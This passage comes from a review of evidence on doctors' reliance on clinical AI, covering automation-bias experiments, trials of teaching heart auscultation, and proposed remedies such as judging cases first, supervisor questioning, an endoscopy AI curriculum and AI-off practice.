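Citations and reasoning make some checks faster but not others. A physician can quickly see whether a source supports the system's answer, but may need much longer to establish whether the source applies to the patient. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study seem to have relied on the quick check instead of the slow one, and it usually served them well. Step-by-step reasoning may be more useful to a radiologist who has the images open and can compare each step with them than to a doctor who has only the chatbot's summary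 of a patient.

### Error rates and stakes

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than a good system would be in a clinic. Its output was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms in the main part of the German experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, two of eight X-rays in Gaube and colleagues' study, and 28 of 60 mammograms in the British one. Two-thirds of the British mammograms showed cancer, compared with five or six in every 1,000 in the Swedish screening trial. Researchers need such high rates because, at realistic rates, each radiologist would have to read thousands of images to see a few errors.

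When the AI errs often in an experiment, participants who notice several mistakes may become suspicious and catch more of the rest, so the experiment would underestimate how often doctors would follow a rare mistake. But if researchers invent errors more misleading than those real software makes, the experiment would overestimate this. These experiments cannot show how many patients AI errors harm, since that also depends on how often the software errs in practice.

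Some systems used in hospitals are very inaccurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an evaluation of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed before anyone tested it independently. The model missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poor it was, probably because they saw one alert at a time and had no list of the patients it had missed. An error rate of 30 or 50% is therefore realistic for some tools that doctors use, though not for a good mammography system.

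The lack of real patients probably matters as much as the error rate. Participants may put in less effort because nobody will be harmed, or be more careful than usual because researchers are scoring them. They also cannot question the patient again, ask a colleague or order another test. On a ward, one of these steps would catch some wrong diagnoses before treatment began, as a catheter study did for the elderly man whose ultrasound had understated his valve disease.

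Researchers have started to use more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, notes that most earlier trials used written cases. In this study, AI made suggestions during spoken consultations with simulated patients, while the physicians were still asking questions and forming their ideas. It too found signs of overreliance.

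The best evidence from real care is more reassuring, but it comes from a trial without planted errors, which could not show whether physicians would have noticed a serious one. In that randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that the physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. They may have checked it carefully, ignored it, or mostly agreed with it already.

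## Trials of teaching the physical examination

Medical students can learn to recognise common heart murmurs from recordings within a few hours. There is much less evidence that this training makes them better at examining real patients or that the improvement lasts. The main reviews of such training found no study that measured whether patients benefited. Most of the research is about the heart, so it is a poor guide to teaching examination of the abdomen or the nervous system.

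### Repeated listening

The simplest method is to play students the same sounds repeatedly. *Training auscultatory skills* cites a controlled study in which 41 second-year medical students listened to each of four basic murmurs 500 times, about half of them under supervision and the rest on their own. Average scores for recognising the murmurs rose from 14% to 85% in the supervised group and from 21% to 86% in the unsupervised group. The average for ten students who did no extra listening rose from 24% to 32%, which could be due to chance.

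This is a large gain for little work, since all 2,000 repetitions would take about half an hour if each was a single heartbeat. But the students learned only four murmurs, and the test probably used recordings much like the ones they had practised with. Supervision made no difference, so students can apparently do this kind of practice without a teacher.

*A randomized, controlled trial of an innovative, multimedia instructional program* tested similar practice on a harder problem, telling the harmless murmurs of healthy children from those that indicate heart disease. The researchers made six ten-minute online lessons from recordings of real patients. They randomly assigned 87 third-year students to get access either after a first test or only after a second test four weeks later. On the second test, students who already had access scored 60.5% and the others scored 20.0%.

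That score counted only correct answers given with at least moderate confidence, so part of the gap may reflect greater confidence. However, the students given the lessons also did significantly better when the researchers ignored confidence. Those who opened four or more lessons did best, though they may have been more motivated.

### From mannequins to patients

Unlike a recording, a mannequin can teach a student where to put the stethoscope. The best-known is Harvey, which dates from 1968. *Use of Simulation Based Training to Enhance Cardiac Auscultation Proficiency* describes how Harvey's murmurs change as the stethoscope moves across the chest. Students can also feel Harvey's pulses and watch the veins in its neck.

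*Simulation-Based Training for Cardiac Auscultation Skills* (McKinney, Cook and colleagues, 2012) combined ten studies that measured the skills of 1,074 learners after simulator training. The average gain was 0.87 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 81st percentile of untrained students. But half of the studies had no comparison group and tested the same people before and after the course. The average gain in those studies was 1.41 standard deviations. In the three randomised trials it was 0.33, which would move an average student only to the 63rd percentile. People often improve between two tests because of their other teaching or because they know what to expect the second time, so 0.33 is the better estimate.

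McKinney and colleagues saw no need for more studies that only compare simulator training with no extra training, but researchers still do them. Hidalgo, Navajas and Chizner (2025), in *Teaching Cardiac Auscultation*, tested 58 residents before and after a seven-hour online course that used sounds from the Harvey simulator.

In *Effectiveness of high- and low-fidelity simulation-based medical education in teaching cardiac auscultation*, Osborne, Brown and Mostafa (2022) pooled only randomised trials and found that simulators produced a large gain in knowledge but no clear gain in skill. The apparent disagreement with McKinney and colleagues is partly about labels, because Osborne and colleagues counted recognising murmurs as knowledge, even when students listened to real patients on a ward. Their estimate for skill was also so imprecise that it was compatible with a large gain or a large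 loss. In at least two of the five trials behind that estimate, the comparison group had practised with real patients or actors instead of receiving no extra teaching.

Students who can recognise a murmur on a mannequin may still miss one in a patient. The table shows four comparisons that tested learners on real patients. The details come from the two reviews above and from *Physical Examination Education in Graduate Medical Education* (Mookherjee, Pheatt and colleagues, 2013), which reviewed 14 controlled studies of residents.

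| Training | Learners | Comparison | Result with real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and a computer tutorial, 2 hours | 108 students | No course, but a year further on in medical school | 82% correct, compared with 75% |
| Harvey, 8 hours | 56 residents | Cardiology rotation alone | No significant difference in diagnosis |
| Recorded murmurs, 3 hours | 72 junior doctors | No course | No significant difference in diagnosis |
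| Harvey, 3 hours | 37 students | Recordings on a CD | No significant difference |

Of the four trials, only the one by Butter and colleagues clearly succeeded, and it was also the only one that was not randomised. All the third-year students in the course had to reach a pass mark set by a panel of experts. They scored 94% on simulated heart sounds, compared with 74% for untrained fourth-year students. With real patients, the lead shrank from 20 percentage points to seven. The untrained students did about equally well on both tests, so the lead more likely shrank because the trained students had partly learned the simulator's particular sounds than because the patients were harder to diagnose. A seven-point lead over students with an extra year of experience is still a good result for two hours of training.

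The reviews describe the eight-hour Harvey course differently. Osborne and colleagues present it as effective because trained residents improved by 15% at diagnosing mitral stenosis, while the others did not improve. Mookherjee and colleagues report no significant benefit for diagnosis overall. Each resident examined only three patients, so an improvement on one disease is weak evidence that the course worked.

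Students' learning also seems to be quite specific to the condition they are taught. McKinney and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 86 first-year students each learned one of three heart conditions on the Harvey simulator and then examined a real patient with a leaking mitral valve. Students who had learned that condition made the diagnosis more often than those who had learned one of the others. A course therefore has to cover the particular murmurs that doctors will need to recognise, because practice at listening in general may not carry over.

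Expensive equipment matters less. In the comparison of the Harvey mannequin with a CD, students who used the CD heard more examples of each murmur, which may have made up for not having the mannequin. A medical school that wants its students to recognise murmurs could reasonably start with recordings, which cost very little.

### Teaching with real patients

Favrat, Pécoud and Jaussi tested a bedside course in Lausanne, Switzerland, in *Teaching cardiac auscultation to trainees in internal medicine and family practice* (2004). Ten residents examined patients with an experienced cardiologist for 45 minutes a week over five months, attending about 15 sessions on average. Before and after the course, they examined the same 13 patients. The researchers had confirmed these patients' diagnoses by ultrasound, and nobody told the residents the diagnoses between the two tests.

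The residents diagnosed 21% of the patients correctly before the course and 35% afterwards, an increase of about two patients out of 13. Two expert cardiologists diagnosed 62% correctly. But the residents recognised 42% of heart sounds and murmurs both before and after the course. They recognised more of some sounds, such as murmurs between beats, so they must have recognised fewer of others. Favrat and colleagues conclude that the course mainly taught residents to interpret what they heard. That would help doctors like those in Trieste, many of whom described a murmur correctly without knowing its cause. But the study had ten residents and no comparison group, so the improvement could have come partly from meeting the same patients again.

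A larger trial did have a comparison group. According to Mookherjee and colleagues, it assigned about 80 residents to one of two kinds of bedside teaching or to their usual ward teaching. In one, a teacher demonstrated the heart examination and the residents practised it. In the other, the residents examined a patient, compared their findings and went back to the patient until they agreed. After a few hours of either, residents scored 10 to 12 percentage points higher for technique than the comparison group, or three or four more correct steps. Their scores for identifying the patient's abnormalities improved less, and only the residents who had compared findings did significantly better than the comparison group, by five points, or about two more findings.

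Technique may be easier to teach than accuracy because a teacher can see and correct a badly placed hand but cannot hear what the resident hears. In two randomised trials in the same review, trained patients taught residents to examine joints or the pelvis, and the residents' technique improved after a single session. Trained patients also marked the residents, who may have scored well partly by copying the routine they had just learned. Neither trial tested whether the residents could detect disease.

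*A novel bedside cardiopulmonary physical diagnosis curriculum for internal medicine postgraduate training* (Garibaldi, Niessen and colleagues, 2017) describes a course built into interns' normal ward work at Johns Hopkins. Interns had four half-hour sessions a week, about eight hours in total, and spent three-quarters of the sessions with patients in the hospital. Halfway through the year, only interns who had taken the course had improved significantly on an online test of heart examination. This does not establish that they improved more than the others. Among interns who answered the mid-year survey, the group that had missed the course was smaller, and a smaller group can make the same gain without reaching statistical significance.

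The Stanford 25, a programme associated with Abraham Verghese, teaches 25 bedside examination techniques through hands-on sessions and online videos. None of the studies in the reviews by McKinney, Osborne or Mookherjee and their colleagues evaluated it, so they provide no evidence on whether doctors who attend the sessions become more accurate.

### Feedback and deliberate practice

Many teachers favour deliberate practice, in which learners repeat a skill while a teacher assesses them, tells them specifically what to change and checks that they improve. Mookherjee and colleagues judged that seven of the 14 studies they reviewed had used it or possibly used it. Residents improved in six of those seven studies and in three of the other seven. If deliberate practice made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence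 for it.

Two of the studies illustrate why feedback might help. In one, residents attended 12 hour-long lectures with video and recorded sounds. They liked the lectures but did no better than a comparison group on a written test or when examining an actor. In the other, residents spent an hour learning to examine the thyroid gland, and part of that hour was spent examining a real patient while a teacher checked their findings. They became better at identifying abnormalities, although their technique did not improve. The comparison is loose because the two courses taught different things, but the shorter one let residents find out when their findings were wrong.

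Doctors probably need this feedback because they are poor judges of their own skill. Favrat and colleagues found no significant relationship between residents' confidence in listening to hearts and their accuracy. Garibaldi and colleagues compared new interns with doctors who had just finished their first year, before the course existed. The more experienced doctors were more confident that they could judge the neck veins and tell murmurs apart, but they scored about the same on the heart test, though fewer than half of them took it.

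Conversely, Mookherjee and colleagues list a web course by Criley and colleagues that raised residents' test scores but not their confidence. Teachers who measure only their students' confidence or satisfaction could therefore easily misjudge whether a course worked.

Researchers have tested feedback less than its reputation suggests. Of the 18 simulator studies that McKinney and colleagues reviewed, only one provided intensive feedback from more than one source, and only one required students to practise until they reached a set standard. The evidence for practice time is somewhat better. In the ten studies that measured skill, gains tended to be larger when training was longer (a correlation of 0.59), but with so few studies this could be chance.

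### Ultrasound as part of the lesson

Ultrasound could give students feedback at the bedside within minutes. A student who thinks a mitral valve is leaking could commit to that diagnosis and then scan the heart to check it. The diagnosis has to come first, because a student who has already seen the scan has nothing left to predict. Working in this order would restore the habit that Chothia's trainees in Cape Town had before patients began arriving already scanned.

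The Johns Hopkins course included a session in which interns reviewed the ultrasound of a patient they had already examined. *A Multifaceted Resident-Led Physical Exam Course* (Dean, Morrow et al., 2021) describes a two-week course for 22 medical students that combined examination rounds with bedside ultrasound, lectures and discussions of research. Both courses included so much other teaching that the effect of ultrasound can't be isolated. A useful trial would give every student the same patients and teacher, but let only half the students check their findings with an ultrasound scanner.

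A related study is discouraging. *Employment of color Doppler echocardiographic video clips in a cardiac auscultation class* added ultrasound videos of leaking valves to a three-hour simulator class for 250 students and compared their results with those of earlier classes. Its subtitle reports a "discrepancy between students' satisfaction and learning". But the students could watch the videos before or after listening, so they did not have to commit to an answer before seeing them. The videos also showed a typical leak, whereas a scan of the patient would have shown students whether they were right.

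### How long the improvement lasts

Most of these studies tested people soon after they finished the course. In the trial of children's murmurs, the two tests were four weeks apart, but a student could have done the last lesson the day before the second test. *How do novices learn physical examination skills?* (Danielson, Venugopal and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how medical schools introduce the examination, and the studies it included also mostly measured short-term results.

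*Training auscultatory skills* compared simulated heart sounds with extra bedside teaching in a randomised trial. Neither group did significantly better, and the best student scored 28 out of 40. Students whose last lesson was longer ago tended to score slightly lower. This trend was not significant, but it is consistent with students soon forgetting what they learn in a short course.

There is some evidence of a longer effect. *A prospective study on the efficacy of patient simulation* reports that students who had practised individually on a simulator were better at recognising a leaking mitral valve and at drawing heart sounds. They were no better with lung sounds. The researchers suspect this was because their teaching had students graph heart sounds but not lung sounds. The doctors in Trieste who had chosen an hour with a mannequin as students also scored higher, but this is only weak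 evidence of a lasting effect. One course may not be enough, so a hospital that wants its doctors to keep these skills would be wise to plan regular practice and retesting.

### Examinations as an incentive

Another way to improve skills is to require doctors to demonstrate them. Between 2004 and 2020, most American medical students had to pass Step 2 Clinical Skills, part of the national licensing examination. *Making the grade* describes the test, in which each candidate saw 12 standardised patients (people trained to play patients). Candidates took a history, did a relevant physical examination and wrote up their notes. The standardised patients used checklists to score what the candidates did.

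The organisers suspended the test early in the pandemic and abandoned it in January 2021. *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination* reports that many students welcomed this because they considered the test expensive and unnecessary. Doctors can now get an American licence by passing only computer-based examinations. Medical schools in Florida afterwards set up a shared assessment of their own. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative*, which describes that assessment, accepts most of the criticisms of the test but argues that it had "undoubtedly" made schools and students take clinical skills seriously.

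That is plausible for interviewing and technique, but the test gave students little reason to become accurate. Garibaldi and colleagues point out that it did not directly assess whether students could identify abnormalities in real patients.

The 118 Johns Hopkins doctors who took the online heart test in 2015 and 2016 averaged 60.6. Garibaldi and colleagues compared this with the average of 61.5 among 225 residents who took the same test in the 2006 study by Vukanovic-Criley and colleagues. Many of those earlier residents had probably finished medical school before the Step 2 Clinical Skills licensing test began. If that test had greatly improved students' ability to recognise heart disease, the later group should have done better. The comparison is rough because the later doctors all came from one hospital, but it is also some evidence against a steep decline in these skills during that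 decade.

The effect of ending the test is hard to isolate because the pandemic disrupted students' training at the same time. *Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Student Performance and Evaluation Scores* found that students who had missed clinical time did worse than earlier students on the physical examination part of a practical test, but better on the written part of the licensing examination. Lost time with patients is enough to explain the lower practical scores. The result suggests that a written examination would not reveal a fall in bedside skill.

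Tests with real patients should give doctors a better reason to become accurate. British doctors have long taken one, called PACES, but British residents did no better than Americans on the recorded heart sounds described earlier. According to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), Garibaldi and colleagues adapted PACES for American interns and piloted it with 72 of them. *Assessing physical examination skills using direct observation and volunteer patients* (2020) reports that each intern examined volunteers with an abnormality of the heart, lungs or nervous system, then proposed a diagnosis and a plan. Two teachers who had examined the same volunteers scored the intern and gave feedback afterwards. The pilot combined a test with most elements of deliberate practice, but researchers would need to test the interns again later to find out whether it improved their skills.

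### Effects on practice and patients

Only two of the 14 studies that Mookherjee and colleagues reviewed measured what residents did in their ordinary work. In one, 15 residents spent three or four half-days examining patients under supervision in a breast clinic. They later recorded more screening breast examinations than 13 other residents did. In the other, teachers supervised residents as they examined children's genitals, with a goal of six examinations in six months. The residents became more confident, but their knowledge and their records of such examinations did not improve.

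The breast clinic study shows that training can change how often doctors examine patients, at least for a specific examination. This matters because most of the harmful oversights Verghese and colleagues collected involved an examination nobody had done. But the records could not show whether the residents found more cancers or merely examined more women.

Garibaldi and colleagues also hoped that their course would lead interns to order fewer CT scans and heart ultrasounds, but they did not test this in their 2017 paper. Fewer scans would save money but would benefit patients only if doctors did not miss more disease. A better trial would randomly assign hospital teams to bedside teaching, then have independent doctors re-examine a sample of their patients and count the important findings each team had missed. This trial would need many more doctors than the studies above, because doctors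 miss important findings much less often than they give wrong answers on a test of murmurs.

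## Training and working methods for doctors who use AI

Examination skill gives a doctor independent evidence, but the doctor may still trust a machine over it. In the experiments described earlier, doctors often dropped answers they had got right on their own. Educators have therefore proposed remedies that deal directly with how doctors use AI. Researchers have tested warnings about the software's mistakes, having people judge a case before they see the AI's answer, and signals of how far to trust the advice. Courses in AI literacy, which teach how the software works and where it fails, have had one discouraging test. Practice on planted errors and AI-off sessions, in which doctors work with the software disabled, are popular proposals that seem to be untested.

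### Warnings about mistakes

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the software can be wrong, so that they might search the whole image. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested this in three experiments, each with 40 volunteers untrained in reading mammograms. The volunteers learned to recognise a few examples of tumours and then looked for them in mammograms, some of which had a red box on a suspicious area. The box was in the right place for 60% of the tumours and in the wrong place for 20%. The other 20% had no box.

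In the first experiment, half of the volunteers read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and half read that the boxes could cause them to miss one. The warning made no difference. The researchers then strengthened both messages, telling one group that the boxes were accurate and should be used, and the other that they were often incorrect and should be ignored. This time the warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when a box marked a healthy breast. It still found about as many of the correctly marked cancers as the other group.

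The evidence for these two improvements is fairly weak, because the results were only about twice as likely with a warning that worked as with one that did nothing. A combined measure of how well the volunteers told cancer from healthy tissue gave stronger support. In the third experiment, only 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer, and the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. The boxes influenced even volunteers told to ignore them.

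In the second experiment, the warning also made no significant difference to the detection of cancers that had no box. This matters for screening because missing prompts did the most harm among the British mammogram readers. A warning may help people look away from a misplaced box without making them search an unmarked image more carefully.

Radiologists might respond differently from the volunteers in the second experiment, who averaged less than two seconds per mammogram, while the British readers took 25 seconds or more. Every volunteer also read either praise or a warning, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the praise. A hospital is also unlikely to buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it. Kunar and Watson recommend training that shows staff when the software tends to fail, which is more specific than the warnings they tested.

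### Judging the case first

A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has to look at all the evidence without the AI's influence. If the two diagnoses differ, the doctor then has to decide which to trust instead of gradually deferring to the AI.

American regulators required this order for early mammography software. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists had to interpret the mammogram before they saw the software's marks, and were not allowed to dismiss their own findings because the software had not marked them. Even so, the radiologists in the large American study by Lehman and colleagues did no better with such software than without it, and may have done worse. Some may not have followed the rule on busy days.

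Laboratory evidence is more favourable. Kunar and Watson describe an earlier experiment by Kunar, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People in that experiment missed fewer cancers when they examined the mammogram before the computer's boxes appeared than when the boxes appeared with it.

The most relevant trial for language models is by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, who randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working. Their system was designed so that the clinician and the AI would assess a case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors can therefore benefit from good advice without first committing to their own assessment. Overall scores cannot show whether committing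 first protects them from bad advice.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer may not fully protect doctors from its mistakes. The dermatology physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues answered each question before they saw the system's answer, but still gave up about a third of the correct answers it contradicted. They might have given up more if they had seen the system's answer first, but the study had no group that did.

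Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Bridging the experience gap*, had junior anaesthesiologists make an independent decision on simulated cases before they used AI. The juniors in the comparison group had no AI, so the study cannot separate the effect of deciding first from the effect of the AI's advice. A better trial would give all participants the same AI, with the same errors, and vary only whether they saw its output before or after making their own decision.

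Judging first also takes time, because the doctor does the whole task before getting any help. For mammograms this may be unavoidable, since a radiologist has to search the whole image anyway to catch cancers the software did not mark. Judging first is less practical in colonoscopy, where the software draws a box around a polyp as soon as it detects one. An endoscopist who wanted to look first without the software would have to inspect each stretch of bowel twice.

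### Confidence signals and reminders

Another approach is to interrupt doctors when they are about to accept the AI's advice, for example by asking for their reasons or showing how reliable the advice is likely to be. The Polish researchers suggested techniques of this kind in their reply to the letter from van de Sande and colleagues. They cited Kunar and Watson's experiments in support, but giving student volunteers a written warning is very different from prompting an endoscopist during a procedure.

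*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a signal. Seventy-two physicians already trained in using AI evaluated six written cases with recommendations from a language model. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, the model was ChatGPT-5.1, and one group also saw two reminders, one giving the model's usual accuracy and the other a colour code for confidence in the particular case. The trial was designed to compare how often the two groups accepted incorrect recommendations, which isolates the effect of the reminders better than comparing right and wrong advice would.

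In a clinic, the value of such a signal would depend on whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. If a wrong diagnosis comes with a green label, the doctor has one more reason to accept it. The British readers may have used the software's scores as such a signal, since low scores on false marks seemed to reassure them that a healthy woman was healthy.

Designers can also change how the software presents its findings. A box on a mammogram draws the eye and covers some of the tissue. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested software that instead showed a message beside the image, saying that a cancer might be present. They varied how certain the message sounded, and this affected how well people detected cancers.

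### Questions from a supervisor

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, propose that a supervising doctor ask the questions. Their method, called DEFT-AI, is for a supervisor whose student or resident has used AI on a case. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for teachers, sets out its five steps:

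1. **Diagnosis:** The supervisor asks for the learner's own reasoning and for the prompts the learner typed, to separate the learner's thinking from the AI's output.
2. **Evidence:** The learner gives the evidence for and against the diagnosis and says whether they read the sources the AI cited.
3. **Feedback:** The learner considers where their reasoning differed from the AI's, and which was right.
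4. **Teaching:** The supervisor reinforces both clinical reasoning and knowledge of AI.
5. **AI recommendation:** The supervisor advises the learner on using AI safely.

Suppose a student reports that a chatbot has diagnosed pneumonia. In the first two steps, the supervisor might learn that the student never listened to the patient's chest, so the chatbot based its diagnosis on symptoms alone. A supervisor who discussed only the chatbot's answer could easily miss this.

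The fifth step can include choosing how closely to work with AI. OncoDaily's *Diego Díaz García Highlights NEJM Paper on AI in Clinical Education* lists two styles from the article. A "centaur" divides the tasks with the AI, while a "cyborg" works with it throughout each task. A centaur might examine the patient and reach a diagnosis alone, then have the AI draft the letter.

Abdulnour and colleagues present DEFT-AI in a review article, not a trial. They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. That is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show whether DEFT-AI solves it. The method includes specific feedback, which probably helps doctors learn to examine patients.

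The five-step approach also relies on supervisors having time and knowledge they may lack. A supervisor who is too busy to watch trainees examine patients may not have time to go through five steps with them about using a chatbot. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) acknowledges that many learners will know more about AI than their teachers. The third step is also difficult at the time, because neither person may yet know whether the learner or the AI was right. Returning to the case after the test results arrive would make the feedback more useful.

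### The European curriculum for endoscopists

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has gone further than most professional bodies in setting out what doctors should learn before and while they use AI. In December 2025, the society published online *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, in which Mori, Kopylov and colleagues list six requirements.

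| Requirement | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|
| Basic competence in standard endoscopy | 93% |
| A basic understanding of AI | 90% |
| Educational programmes with practical training on approved systems | 99% |
| Awareness of automation bias and of biases against AI | 93% |
| Training not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions | 97% |
| Monitoring of measures such as ADR before, during and after AI is introduced | 92% |

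The evidence for these requirements is thin. The society searched the literature but found too few prospective studies to grade, so it relied on expert opinion. The experts voted anonymously and approved every statement in the first round. This agreement is unsurprising, since few endoscopists would argue that doctors should rely exclusively on AI. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly supports the first requirement, although several suggest that doctors need basic skills to benefit from the software.

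To reduce automation bias, the curriculum recommends fewer false alarms, a lighter mental load, clearer interfaces and thorough training on the particular system. Mori and colleagues state that there is no established way to eliminate such biases, and that no study has addressed training in how to interact with AI. The second claim is a little too strong, because Kunar and Watson had tested instructions of this kind. But awareness alone may not achieve much, since planted errors still misled physicians in the trial described earlier after a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

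The sixth requirement is probably the most useful, because a clinic that follows it could detect a fall like the one in Poland. Mori and colleagues suggest that clinics might need a period without AI to measure unaided skill, and might consider removing a system that does harm. But clinics would have to pool their doctors' results. If an endoscopist with a true ADR of 28% does 100 colonoscopies without AI, chance alone could produce a result anywhere from about 19% to 37%, so a clinic could not tell a six-point fall in one doctor's performance from bad luck.

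The curriculum does not require practice on planted errors, but Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, propose a similar exercise. It uses simulations in which the software and the endoscopist disagree, to expose both excessive trust and excessive distrust. In a clinic, a doctor may never find out that the software missed a polyp, whereas a simulation can reveal the error at once.

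Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), the society's team, agreed in *Reply to Lei et al* that simulation was a possible approach and explained that weak evidence had limited their statement to raising awareness. Simulations could also backfire, because people who see software make a mistake tend to discount its later advice, even when it is right. Endoscopists who practised on dozens of errors might begin to dismiss correct prompts. A trial would have to test them afterwards on realistic cases in which errors were rare, and count both the errors they caught and the correct prompts they rejected.

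### Working with the AI switched off

Van de Sande and colleagues define AI-off practice as periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled, so that doctors maintain their unaided detection skills. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend such sessions for trainees. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule practice without any digital aids and to accept some inefficiency and risk while trainees learn. None of them cites a trial in which AI-off sessions preserved skills.

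The proposal assumes that skill fades because doctors stop practising it. This is plausible over several years, but the Polish endoscopists may instead have got used to waiting for the software's box, and a few more unaided days might not have changed that habit. A complete break from the software, as in Norway, may work better than scattered days without it, but a trial would have to compare the two.

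AI-off sessions also deprive real patients of any benefit from the software. In the American veterans' hospitals, access to CADe raised ADR by nearly five percentage points relative to the control hospitals. If a clinic with a similar benefit did one colonoscopy in ten without the software, about one in 200 of its patients would go home with an adenoma that the doctor would otherwise have found. The sessions may still be worthwhile if they prevent a larger loss, but no study has shown that they do. Simulation avoids this problem and should be easy to arrange in radiology, where hospitals can use stored mammograms with known diagnoses.

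Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in lung procedures from ten countries. Of these, 84% wanted structured training without AI, 73% were concerned that routine AI use would erode skills, and 83% were concerned about trainees. Only 38% already knew what automation bias was, but 81% considered it relevant after reading a definition. AI was still uncommon in the specialty in most of these countries, so the survey mostly measures doctors' expectations.

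### Students and residents who learn with AI

Most trials of AI with trainees measure how well the trainees perform while the AI is on, so these trials cannot show whether trainees have failed to acquire a skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* (Ho, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies. In one, trainees who had done fewer than 500 procedures had an adenoma detection rate of 57.5% with computer-aided detection and 44.5% without it. In another, novices missed 19% of adenomas with AI and 44% without it, while experts without AI missed 27%.

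Ho and colleagues consider results like these support for using AI in colonoscopy training, but the results are at least as good evidence that trainees depend on the software. A novice who matches an expert with it on may still miss far more adenomas with it off. *Artificial intelligence-assisted esophagogastroduodenoscopy improves procedure quality for endoscopists* has the same problem. It tested software that reminds trainees to inspect 27 sites in the gullet, stomach and duodenum (the first part of the small bowel), and their inspections were more complete with the reminders. The researchers hope trainees will learn the list this way, but only a test without the reminders could show that they had.

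A few studies have measured learning more directly. Ho and colleagues list one from 2009 in which 28 people used software to learn how to interpret video from a swallowed camera. Their average test score rose from 39.5% to 54.4%, but the study compared them only with their own earlier scores, so ordinary teaching might have worked as well.

In Norway, inexperienced endoscopists lost the gains they had made with CADe after it was removed, but they did no worse than before they had used it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gains to persist. These doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had already learned the basics without AI. The Kraków endoscopists who trained with CADe later found more adenomas without it than their conventionally trained colleagues did. Neither study randomly assigned beginners to learn with or without CADe, but together they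 give little support to the fear that it prevents people from learning colonoscopy.

There is more opinion than measurement on how language models affect the learning of diagnostic reasoning. El Tarhouny and Farghaly warn that students who rely on AI may never develop essential skills, and describe changes in the brain that would weaken planning and memory. They report no data of their own and acknowledge that systematic evidence is limited. Abdulnour and colleagues also warn of "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up the AI's mistakes. The finding that more than a third of students missed a model's wrong answers does not establish either problem, because students who had never used AI might have missed them too.

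*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 editorial, discusses two newer studies of medical students. One study followed students who used AI under supervision, but it relied on the students' own reports of their gains, which may not match their actual skill. The other was a simulated experiment that weighed the benefits of AI explanations against the harm of plausible misinformation. The editorial concludes that the effects of AI may depend on the student and the teaching environment.

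### The comparison with pilots

Supporters of AI-off practice often mention pilots, who use automation for most of a flight but must still be able to fly by hand. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cited *Flying the needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann had airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator and found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Because they compared different pilots rather than the same pilots before and after automation, the groups may have differed in ways other than practice.

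The finding about recent practice may well apply to medicine. If it does, hospitals should not exempt senior doctors from unaided practice. The Polish endoscopists' long experience did not prevent their adenoma detection rate from falling.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Flying an approach by hand requires continuous small movements, whereas finding a polyp is mainly a visual search, and the two skills may fade at different rates. Marchi and Corbetta argue for minimum numbers of unaided procedures partly by citing what they describe as an American requirement for manual flying hours. But even a well-chosen number of flying hours would not show how many unaided bronchoscopies a lung specialist needs to perform.

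The failures also differ. A pilot usually gets a warning when an autopilot disconnects and takes over, but an endoscopist gets none when CADe misses a polyp, and so has no reason to think anything has gone wrong. AI-off practice therefore prepares endoscopists well for a day when the system is down, but it may do little for one who searches carefully with the software off and relaxes when it comes back on.

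Mori and colleagues prefer to compare AI with calculators, which may have weakened people's arithmetic but freed them for more important work. They would protect life-critical skills, such as resuscitation, and accept some losses elsewhere. This is reasonable for tasks that software does almost perfectly. People don't need to be good at long division because calculators hardly ever get it wrong and nobody expects users to check the answer. But endoscopists have to find the polyps that the software misses, so they still need to be good at finding polyps themselves.

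## What the evidence implies for human oversight of clinical AI

### How far the comparison with imaging holds

When cardiologists began judging leaking valves by ultrasound instead of by ear, they replaced a weak source of information with a strong new one. The scan showed blood flowing back through the valve, while the stethoscope picked up only the noise that some leaks make.

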